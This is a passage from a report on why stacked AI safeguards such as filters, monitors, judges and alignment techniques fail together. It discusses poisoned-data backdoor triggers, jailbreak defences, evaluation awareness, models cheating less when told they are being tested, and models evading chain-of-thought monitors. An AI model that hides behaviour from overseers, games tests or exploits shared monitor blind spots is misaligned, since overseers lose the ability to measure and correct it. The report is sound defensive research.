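Ghanem cites experiments in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions, and others showing that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost. Larger models may be no safer, even though poisoned text makes up a smaller share of their training data. Researchers found in 2025 that a small and roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to affect models of very different sizes. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion, one batch on a widely copied website could affect both a large model and the small filter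 that guards it.

In the terms of the nuclear models, this is a lethal shock, and the web is the coupling factor. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker has planted a working trigger in data that all three safeguards in the running example share. An attacker with a working trigger will use it, so whatever the safeguards' ordinary miss rates, their joint miss rate is at least about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the claimed one in a million.

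Poisoning is also harder to measure than the other shared causes. Running all three safeguards on the same 10,000 test cases would reveal which cases are hard for all of them, but the test set would almost certainly not include a trigger phrase known only to the attacker, so the results would look the same with or without the poison. Analysts can't estimate a frequency from past events either, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. Ghanem suggests planting harmless markers in public sources and checking which models pick them up. This would at least show whether two safeguards have a common exposure.

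### Differences between models, and failures that matter

Some of the similarity between models on benchmarks comes from the question format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, after allowing for overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal pattern remained, which Ali traced to that small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Safeguards don't choose between lettered options, so they won't inherit this source of agreement.

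Differences between models can also be large enough to be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. They measured how much better two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together than apart, which is a sign of shared patterns. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of questions, correcting for chance and for wrong answers that models in general tend to give.

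The corrected measure was 0.167 for the pairs whose texts were most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose texts were least alike, a fall of 48 per cent. Even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict. For the pairs whose answers were most and least alike in meaning, the figures were 0.141 and 0.139. A developer who picks two models because their answers seem to differ in meaning may therefore gain nothing. The compression measure, however, explains only a modest part of the variation between pairs.

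Two other studies found that models mostly made different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations from Pali by four models and found 150 passages where at least one model made a major error. Only one model made a major error in 132 of these passages, and all four did in none. The audit selected translations that strayed far from the reference versions, which favours errors unique to one model over shared ones. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested safety filters in African languages. Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful content, while other filters tended to flag too much. Combining both kinds would miss less than using the first kind alone, but would raise more false alarms.

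By contrast, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about whether particular writing systems had particular features, and all four were wrong on 172 of them (5.7 per cent). If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each model would have to get 49 per cent of the questions wrong, barely better than chance, to produce that many shared errors.

The errors in all these tests are mistakes of knowledge, and a safeguard's misses may follow a different pattern, particularly when somebody is trying to cause them. There is less direct evidence on safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined defences against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Two defences that read the internal activity of the same network and had learned from the same examples had the highest failure correlation of any pair, 0.646,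 but this was only slightly above the study's baseline. Sharing a network seemed to add little to whatever already made the defences fail on the same attacks.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models from seven families on 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. Without reference material, the models gave a dangerous answer 12 per cent of the time on average, but on the 15 worst questions the rate was between 53 and 97 per cent. Those 15 questions, 7.5 per cent of the test, accounted for at least a third of the dangerous answers.

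Combining models left many of these errors in place. In groups of three, all the models chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9 per cent of questions. If three models erred independently at the average rate of 26.5 per cent, they would all be wrong on only 1.9 per cent of questions, and would not always choose the same wrong option. The conditions under which the models answered, such as the material they received, explained 45 per cent of the variation in the rate of dangerous answers, while model family explained 8 per cent. When clinicians supplied a short, accurate summary of the evidence, that rate fell from 12 to 2.6 per cent.

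## Shared prompts, specifications and tests

Of the six things that Ghanem lists as shared between AI components, three lie wholly or partly outside the model, so safeguards can have them in common even if they come from different companies:

| Dimension | What safeguards may share | Effect of sharing it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and context | System prompts, reference sources, scanners, the software that runs the agent | One planted instruction or configuration mistake reaches every safeguard | Audit the configuration and plant harmless instructions |
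| Method of checking | All are trained models, with no fixed rules or proofs among them | Trained checkers overlook what trained builders get wrong | Measure joint failures for each class of fault |
| Standard applied | One written specification, or one model's expectations | An error in the specification passes every check | Have the owner of the requirement review the specification |

### One vague instruction, nine models

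In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested how much a monitor's accuracy depends on its prompt. The monitors guarded a service that handles many customers at once, where a fault can put one customer's data into another's answer. In each case, a user asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant gave one. The monitor read the exchange and either approved or blocked it. The prompt gave the model the role of the service's privacy monitor and the task of judging whether the session was safe to release, but it didn't describe what a leak looks like.

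Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean sessions they approved. A monitor that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50 per cent. In the easiest version of the task, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in "your delivery address is O+". A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested field scored 100 per cent. Nine language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9 per cent, and the best scored 70 per cent.

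Xu then added a rule to the prompt telling the models to check whether the value is of the right kind for the field and to block the session if it isn't. The average for the seven models that Xu tested with and without the rule rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, a gain of 25 points. Replacing an average model with the best of the nine would have gained 9. The models could tell a blood type from an address, but the original prompt they shared had no instruction to compare the value with the field.

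The rule closed 61 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Xu doesn't explain the rest of the gap, which may reflect the models' abilities. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though a comparison of nine models could only detect a large effect. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may work out the rule for themselves.

Xu's experiment shows that a vague prompt weakens different models at the same time, but Xu reports each model's accuracy and not how often the models missed the same leak. Two monitors can both score about 50 per cent by making opposite errors. When Xu gave models cases that no monitor could decide and let them say so, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98 per cent of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 per cent of clean sessions. Requiring both models to approve a session would stop many leaks but also block most clean sessions.

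### The same evidence for every monitor

Some leaks are invisible to any monitor that reads only one transcript. In the hardest version of the task, Xu drew two values at random from the same short list and decided by a coin toss which belonged to the user. A leaked value then looks exactly like a genuine one. In general, the balanced accuracy of any such monitor is at most

½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much transcripts with leaks differ from clean ones, from 0 if they look alike to 1 if they never do. At a TV of 0, the nine models scored about 50 per cent, the best result possible at that distance.

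If leaks and clean sessions look alike in the transcript, any stack of monitors that reads only the transcript approves both equally often. A stack that approves 95 per cent of clean sessions also approves 95 per cent of these leaks, however many monitors it contains and whoever made them.

Better evidence does help. The service can run the same request again after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes, it probably depended on data that the user should not see. Xu tested monitors with and without this second run, and with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two:

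| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two transcripts, from separate runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the true value on file (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right-hand cell, models were prompted to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time, because the models usually repeated the value they had just read. They needed both a good instruction and good evidence, and if every monitor in a stack lacks one of these, the monitors share a weakness.

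The comparison rule can create such a weakness. When the rule covered only the requested field, monitors caught 99.7 per cent of leaks there but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. A rule that blocked on any difference caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7 per cent of clean sessions, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice. Three monitors that all use the narrow rule would miss nearly every leak outside the requested field.

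### A specification that permits the harm

Verifiers can use different methods and evidence and still apply the same wrong standard. If the safety specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme omits a harm, a correct proof can certify a system that causes it, and so can a second correct proof that uses another method.

Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. They state that the proof depends on the specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. Automatic analysers don't share a language model's blind spots, but they are similarly limited because they only check for the faults their authors had in mind. Whether a program gives the wrong person access, for instance, depends on what the system is for.

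Suppose that three verifiers each miss 1 in 100 harmful events, as in the running example, and that a tenth of those misses are harms that their common specification permits. All three miss these harms every time, so the joint miss rate is

(0.009)³ + 0.001 ≈ 1,001 in a million

This is about a thousand times the claimed rate. The arithmetic is Fleming's, with a β of 0.1, but this kind of shared failure is harder to measure than most. Engineers who use the same specification to decide which test cases are harmful will label the harms it permits as harmless. Their tests will show a miss rate of about 0.9 in 100 for each verifier and a joint miss rate of about 0.73 in a million, with no sign of dependence, so the stack will appear slightly safer than originally claimed. Running all the safeguards on the same cases can reveal uneven difficulty, but not harms that the test labels leave out.

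A common world model has the same effect. In the earlier example of a 10,000-step run, the model had up to about a 1 in 100 chance of an error. Three proofs based on that model all lose their guarantees if it is wrong, so the chance of losing all three is still up to about 1 in 100, though an error doesn't always lead to harm. Cubing 1/100 would be valid only if the proofs used three world models with independent errors.

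There is some evidence that unclear specifications cause AI models to fail together. Ghanem cites a preprint by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 programs from the original anti-missile specification. Many programs failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a factor of three. Knight and Leveson's figures give a factor of 19 for the programs students wrote in the original experiment, although the two sets of programs were not equally reliable. Voting can't correct a misinterpretation of an ambiguous clause if most of the programs share it.

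### Tests as a shared cause

Engineers use tests to estimate how well safeguards work, so a faulty test can distort the estimate for every safeguard it measures. Ghanem cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which a code model scored 68 per cent on a widely used benchmark for finding security flaws. After the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, it scored about 3 per cent. If a developer had used the original benchmark to estimate the miss rates of three safeguards, all three estimates could have been far too low.

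Several models checking a test may all miss the same fault. Xu wrote the first version of the privacy benchmark by hand and asked two leading language models to confirm that no case could be decided from a single transcript. Both approved all 40 cases. A simple statistical test then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Both models had missed this bias, so their agreement added no protection. Correcting the benchmark overturned three of Xu's findings.

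Another problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests. By March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

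More recent figures are higher, though developers measure awareness in different ways:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of comparable cases from real use.
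- Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's system card, the safety document released with the model. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent.
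- *WARP* (2026) tested six models that operate web browsers on four published safety benchmarks. When asked what each task was for, the models classified more than half of the tasks on every benchmark as tests.

These figures don't show how often a model hides bad behaviour, because awareness of being tested can change the results in either direction. In Hsu and Arnesen's test, an agent had to heed a warning it came across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Agents that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, but those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent. Presumably some of them mistook the genuine warning for an attack. Telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling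 them what it measured changed the results substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

Other experiments found that awareness made models look safer. In *WARP*, a statement that the task was an evaluation lowered the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 points, while another sentence of the same length had no such effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment where they could cheat. Adding a line that described it as a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Since the direction of the effect varies, a developer can't correct for awareness by multiplying every measured failure rate by the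 same number. cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's system card is that it gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Several strands of evidence at once

Developers combine several kinds of evidence, hoping one will catch what another misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three: fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The company argues that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone, but doesn't discuss whether they fail independently. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects both fixed tests and simulations based on real conversations, because a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tools.

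Suppose a developer relies on fixed tests, a simulation and an automated audit, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a dangerous tendency. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three miss it. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well in them, the chance that all three miss it is at least 1 in 20, which is 50 times the multiplied figure.

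Observing real use is less exposed to this problem because models seem to suspect a test less often there. But rare failures may not occur during the observation period, and monitors can overlook those that do. Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) points out that if models act on awareness of being tested without expressing it, monitors that read their output will systematically miss it.

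Evidence from tests and evidence from monitoring can also weaken in the same release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes findings that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. An engineer who treated tests and monitoring as independent would have to explain why one new model weakened both.

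Safety cases, the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety, face the same question. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
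- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

If the last claim is false, the third becomes much harder to establish, because people may not see an attempt that a monitor missed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the model's internal activity. Research on internal activity may detect awareness that a model never expresses, so it usefully supplements behavioural evidence.

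### Alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

Developers justify using several imperfect techniques by appealing to defence in depth, the principle of having several protections in case some fail. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that applies this argument to preventing the misuse of AI, and they note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. They argue for it on the grounds that no known technique guarantees safety and that the probability of failure must be very low when a catastrophe is possible.

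This argument justifies adding layers but not multiplying their miss rates. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model and three kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. Developers can't assume that layers are independent and have to design them to be, as OpenAI's lessons from the Hugging Face break-in imply.

Dung and Mai examined how far the weaknesses of seven alignment techniques overlap:

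- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
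- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and training combines the results into a stronger system.

They then asked whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. In the table, "risk" means yes, a dash means no, and a question mark means unclear.

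| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | – | – | – | ? | – | risk | risk |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | risk | risk | risk | risk | – | ? | – |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | risk | risk | risk | – | risk | – | – |
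| AI systems collude | – | risk | risk | risk | – | ? | – |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | risk | risk | risk | risk | – | – | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | risk | risk | risk | risk | – | – | – |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | risk | risk | risk | risk | risk | – | risk |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training, and their weaknesses overlap the most. All five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten the other two, so adding them doesn't cover any of RLHF's weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because all three rely on the standard training process and on judging work being easier than doing it.

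Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, and it is the only condition in the table that threatens both debate and representation engineering. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining these two, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. The table lists few weaknesses for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but both are costly, and a technique adds no layer of protection if developers won't pay for it.

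The analysis is conceptual, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. They didn't run any of the techniques against each other, and they chose the seven conditions from the literature without claiming that the list is complete. Their text and table are inconsistent in places. Deception and collusion aren't listed as weaknesses of iterated amplification in the table, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that the AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting those warnings would double the technique's weaknesses from two to four. The study leaves out monitoring and evaluation, so its findings have little bearing on filters like the three in the running example.

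The marks also don't provide probabilities. Two techniques can both be at risk under a condition and still fail at different times, or fail only rarely. A budget needs the probability of each condition and the chance that all the techniques fail under it. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that models pretend to be aligned from early in training, and that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation would then each fail half the time, independently. The chance that models pretend to be aligned and all three techniques fail is 1/50 × 1/8, or 1 in 400.

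The arithmetic is the same as for the 2 per cent of hard threats, but here the failure persists. A hard threat may be followed by an easy one, whereas a model that has learned to deceive its trainers stays deceptive for as long as it is in use. The techniques that failed to correct it therefore provide no protection against any later threat from that model.

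## Measured joint failures of AI safeguards

Dung and Mai could identify where alignment techniques share weaknesses, but not how often the techniques fail together. Two preprints from 2026 measured joint failures of filters and monitors. One tested safeguards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, without an attacker. The other tested jailbreak defences against an automated attacker.

### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

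Both preprints report the failure correlation φ between pairs of safeguards. If the two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the multiplied estimate, and the second corrects it for overlap between the misses. The formula only rearranges the definition of φ, so it holds regardless of why the safeguards fail together.

The correction matters most for safeguards that rarely miss. Suppose φ is 0.4. If two safeguards each miss half of all threats, 35 per cent of threats will get past both, which is 1.4 times the 25 per cent given by multiplying their miss rates. If each misses 1 in 100, about 4 in 1,000 will get past both, which is about 41 times the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying.

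Even so, the second safeguard in the better pair stops about 60 per cent of the threats that get past the first. That reduces the risk by a factor of 2.5, where an engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would have expected the second safeguard to reduce it by a factor of 100. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the preprint on jailbreak defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed note that correlation reduces the benefit of stacking safeguards but does not eliminate it.

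A low φ can also be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one safeguard misses 1 in 100 threats and the other misses 1 in 10, φ cannot exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker safeguard adds nothing, because it misses every threat that the better one misses.

### One set of rules and four AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command that deletes files or copies out private data. Of the 1,119 actions in the test set, 560 were labelled to be blocked and 379 to be allowed. Yang excluded the other 180, which called only for a warning, from the calculations.

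One safeguard was a set of hand-written rules from Yang's earlier project, *AgentTrust* (2026), that look for dangerous patterns in the text of a command. The other four were language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and a model from OpenAI. A safeguard could also ask for human review, and Yang calculated every result twice, once counting these requests as catches and once as misses.

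In the table, escalations count as catches. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent, and Sonnet missed 17 per cent.

| Safeguards | Joint miss rate from multiplying | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.2% | 4.6% |
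| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the individual miss rates roughly predicted how often the rules and a judge would both miss an action, but for any two Claude judges the actual rate was more than four times the prediction. For Haiku and Opus, φ is 0.43, and the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.011 + 0.43 × 0.094, or about 5.2 per cent. Haiku and Opus both missed 29 of the 560 actions, and Sonnet, as a third judge, caught only three of those.

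Yang also compared adding a fourth judge to a stack of three with adding the rules. The four possible trios of judges let through 98 actions, counting escalations as misses and counting an action once for each trio that missed it. Adding the remaining judge to each trio caught 22 of these, and adding the rules instead caught 86.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose safeguards have different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the joint miss rate actually observed. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, then

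multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(p̄)

Two safeguards that each miss 1 in 100 threats count as 2 layers if they miss 1 in 10,000 together, as 1.5 layers if they miss 1 in 1,000 together, and as 1 layer if they always fail together. Haiku and Opus, which miss 10.5 per cent each and 5.2 per cent together, count as 1.32 layers.

If the miss rates are equal, the lowest possible score is 1. Otherwise it is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(p̄), the score when every threat that gets past the best safeguard also gets past the others. This floor can be close to the score for independence. Yang tested a second set of rules that missed 85.7 per cent of the dangerous actions. Its pairings with a judge scored between 1.91 and 1.97, nearly the score for independence, but their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88. Yang therefore did not use this set of rules as evidence for independence.

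The main results, with escalations counted as misses, were:

| Stack | Layers in the stack | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The OpenAI judge and a Claude judge | 2 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Three Claude judges | 3 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
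| Rules and all four judges | 5 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

By this measure, a developer with four judges has fewer layers than one with a single judge and a set of rules. The last row is very uncertain because only two of the 560 actions got past all five safeguards. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.14 to 3.81.

These figures differ from the number of independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges and calculated that the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, using the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič applied to averaged estimates. That formula suits a panel that decides by majority, whereas Yang's suits a stack in which it is enough for one safeguard to catch the problem.

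A score measured at one miss rate also doesn't carry over to another. If two judges had the same φ of 0.43 but each missed only 1 in 100 threats, they would miss 4.4 in 1,000 together and count as 1.18 layers instead of 1.32. A developer who raised 0.01 to the power 1.32 would estimate 2.3 in 1,000, about half the rate that a constant φ implies. Yang's data don't show whether φ, the layer count, or neither stays constant as judges improve.

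### A second company, and a newer model

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared misses. The OpenAI judge shared slightly fewer misses with the Claude judges than they shared with each other, but Yang had collected its answers earlier without recording the model version or settings. Yang then tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions and recorded which model answered every request. Paired with each of the other four judges, it scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as two Claude judges. Yang concludes that, among the pairs with reliable records, using different vendors gave no advantage. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

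The separate miss rates changed a lot between runs. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions in the main run, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in another. The older model flagged far more actions, including 76 of the 379 harmless ones, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. But the pattern of joint failures held. In the run with the older model, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37, and the rules paired with a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18.

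Yang had requested Opus 5 for the main run, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the substitution was visible only in the log of which model had answered. The substitution was also uneven, with Opus 4.8 judging 79 per cent of the dangerous actions in the least familiar collection and 32 per cent in the most familiar. A developer who doesn't keep such a log may deploy a different stack from the one they measured.

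### Independent but weak

A safeguard can have a low failure correlation with its partner and still miss many threats. Yang's rules missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in two of the collections, but 52.9 per cent (46 of 87) in the third, which covered cloud services, identity management and automated software builds, areas the default rules were not written for. A safeguard that misses half the threats catches only about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

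Yang tried adding a set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth. It didn't prevent any joint misses, because all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. The rules' score with each judge fell because their own miss rate improved while the joint misses stayed the same. A developer who tracked only the separate miss rates would have recorded an improvement, even though the stack caught no more actions than before.

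In *AgentTrust*, adding a judge to the rules also raised the share of harmless actions that the system flagged, from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent on one collection and from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent on another. Yang had expected the combination to be strictly better than the rules alone. The judge flagged some routine work because it had no information about the project's policies.

### When a safeguard asks for help

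The OpenAI judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other safeguard. If these escalations count as catches, it missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8 per cent, and the number of actions that both it and Opus missed rises from 6 to 27.

Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and each time the judge that escalated looked better when escalations counted as catches. The right choice depends on whether a person reviews the action, and Yang's study had no human reviewers. A risk budget that counts every escalation as a catch assumes that the reviewer misses nothing and has time for every request, including false alarms.

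### How far Yang's result reaches

The data do not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang decided in advance to treat independence as established only if the odds ratio, which is 1 for independent failures, lay between 0.5 and 2 with enough confidence. No pair met this criterion after correction for the number of tests. With escalations counted as catches, the 90 per cent interval for the rules and the OpenAI judge was wide, from 0.31 to 10.02, because there were only two joint misses. The two could therefore fail together less often than chance or much more often.

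All three collections also came from the project that produced the rules, so the rules may suit them unusually well. As a check, Yang ran the rules and three judges on risky commands from RedCode, a benchmark by another team. The rules missed 431 of the 558 commands that all the judges assessed, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but the rules and judges were no longer close to independent.

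No attacker tried to find actions that would get past the whole stack, and every judge used the same prompt template. Yang also tested only two kinds of mechanism, pattern-matching rules and general chat models, and nothing in between, such as a small model trained for the task or a system that limits which tools an agent may use.

### Three ways to measure a stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied what happens when an attacker does respond to the safeguards. They put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak, and later repeated the work with Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. The defences were:

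- two filters that look for statistically unusual text;
- two probes that read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one in the middle;
- a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful content;
- an added prompt that encourages the model to refuse;
- a method that alters copies of the user's prompt and goes with the majority of the answers.

An automated attacker tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours, and another model judged whether it had succeeded. Any one defence could stop an attempt. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three quantities under the name of diversity:

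| Quantity | How to measure it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful behaviours succeed | Whether the safeguards are vulnerable on the same subjects, possibly to different prompts |
| Same input | Send identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether the safeguards miss the same prompts, which is what the two-layer formula requires |
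| Assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards together | How often an attacker beats the system that the developer deploys |

A developer can measure the same-behaviour correlation from ordinary evaluations of single safeguards, but can't use it in the formula to predict how often a given prompt gets past two of them.

### Same behaviour: a correlation with no safeguard present

On Vicuna, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. These figures do not by themselves show that the safeguards share a weakness, because φ was similar when there were no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times on the unprotected model, and the average φ between two runs was 0.62. The attacks tended to succeed on the same behaviours each time. No pair of safeguards was clearly above this baseline. The largest excess was 0.026, much smaller than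 the 0.094 spread between the three baseline estimates.

This means that the experiment can't attribute the safeguards' shared failures to anything the safeguards have in common. The failures are still correlated, since a φ near 0.6 is far from 0. The most likely cause is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, since some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit from Vicuna than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation.

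That share was 34 per cent on Llama-2 and 48 per cent on Vicuna with a different attack method. Yang tried to estimate the same share for pairs of judges and got results from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on which other safeguards defined a hard case and how escalations were counted. Analysts therefore can't subtract a standard allowance for difficulty and attribute the remainder to a shared mechanism.

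The pairs with the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, but a low φ doesn't show that two safeguards fail independently when their failure rates are far apart. The guard let through 3 per cent of attacks, and one of the filters let through 72 per cent. At those rates φ can't exceed about 0.11, and this pair reached that limit, so the filter would have stopped none of the attacks that beat the guard.

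### Same input: filters that never fire

For the same-input measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 attack prompts to every safeguard and to the unprotected model. One filter and the early probe blocked none of them. The φ between them was 1, the maximum, but only because both passed every prompt to the same model. The other filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe blocked 30. On this attacker's prompts, four of the seven safeguards performed almost the same as no safeguard.

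Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such test, because without it a researcher could mistake safeguards that do nothing for safeguards with a shared blind spot. This control is also useful when a safeguard blocks prompts. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its failures correlated with those of the unprotected model at φ = 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without it, so its 64 per cent block rate overstated its protection.

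### Assembled stack: worse than its parts predict

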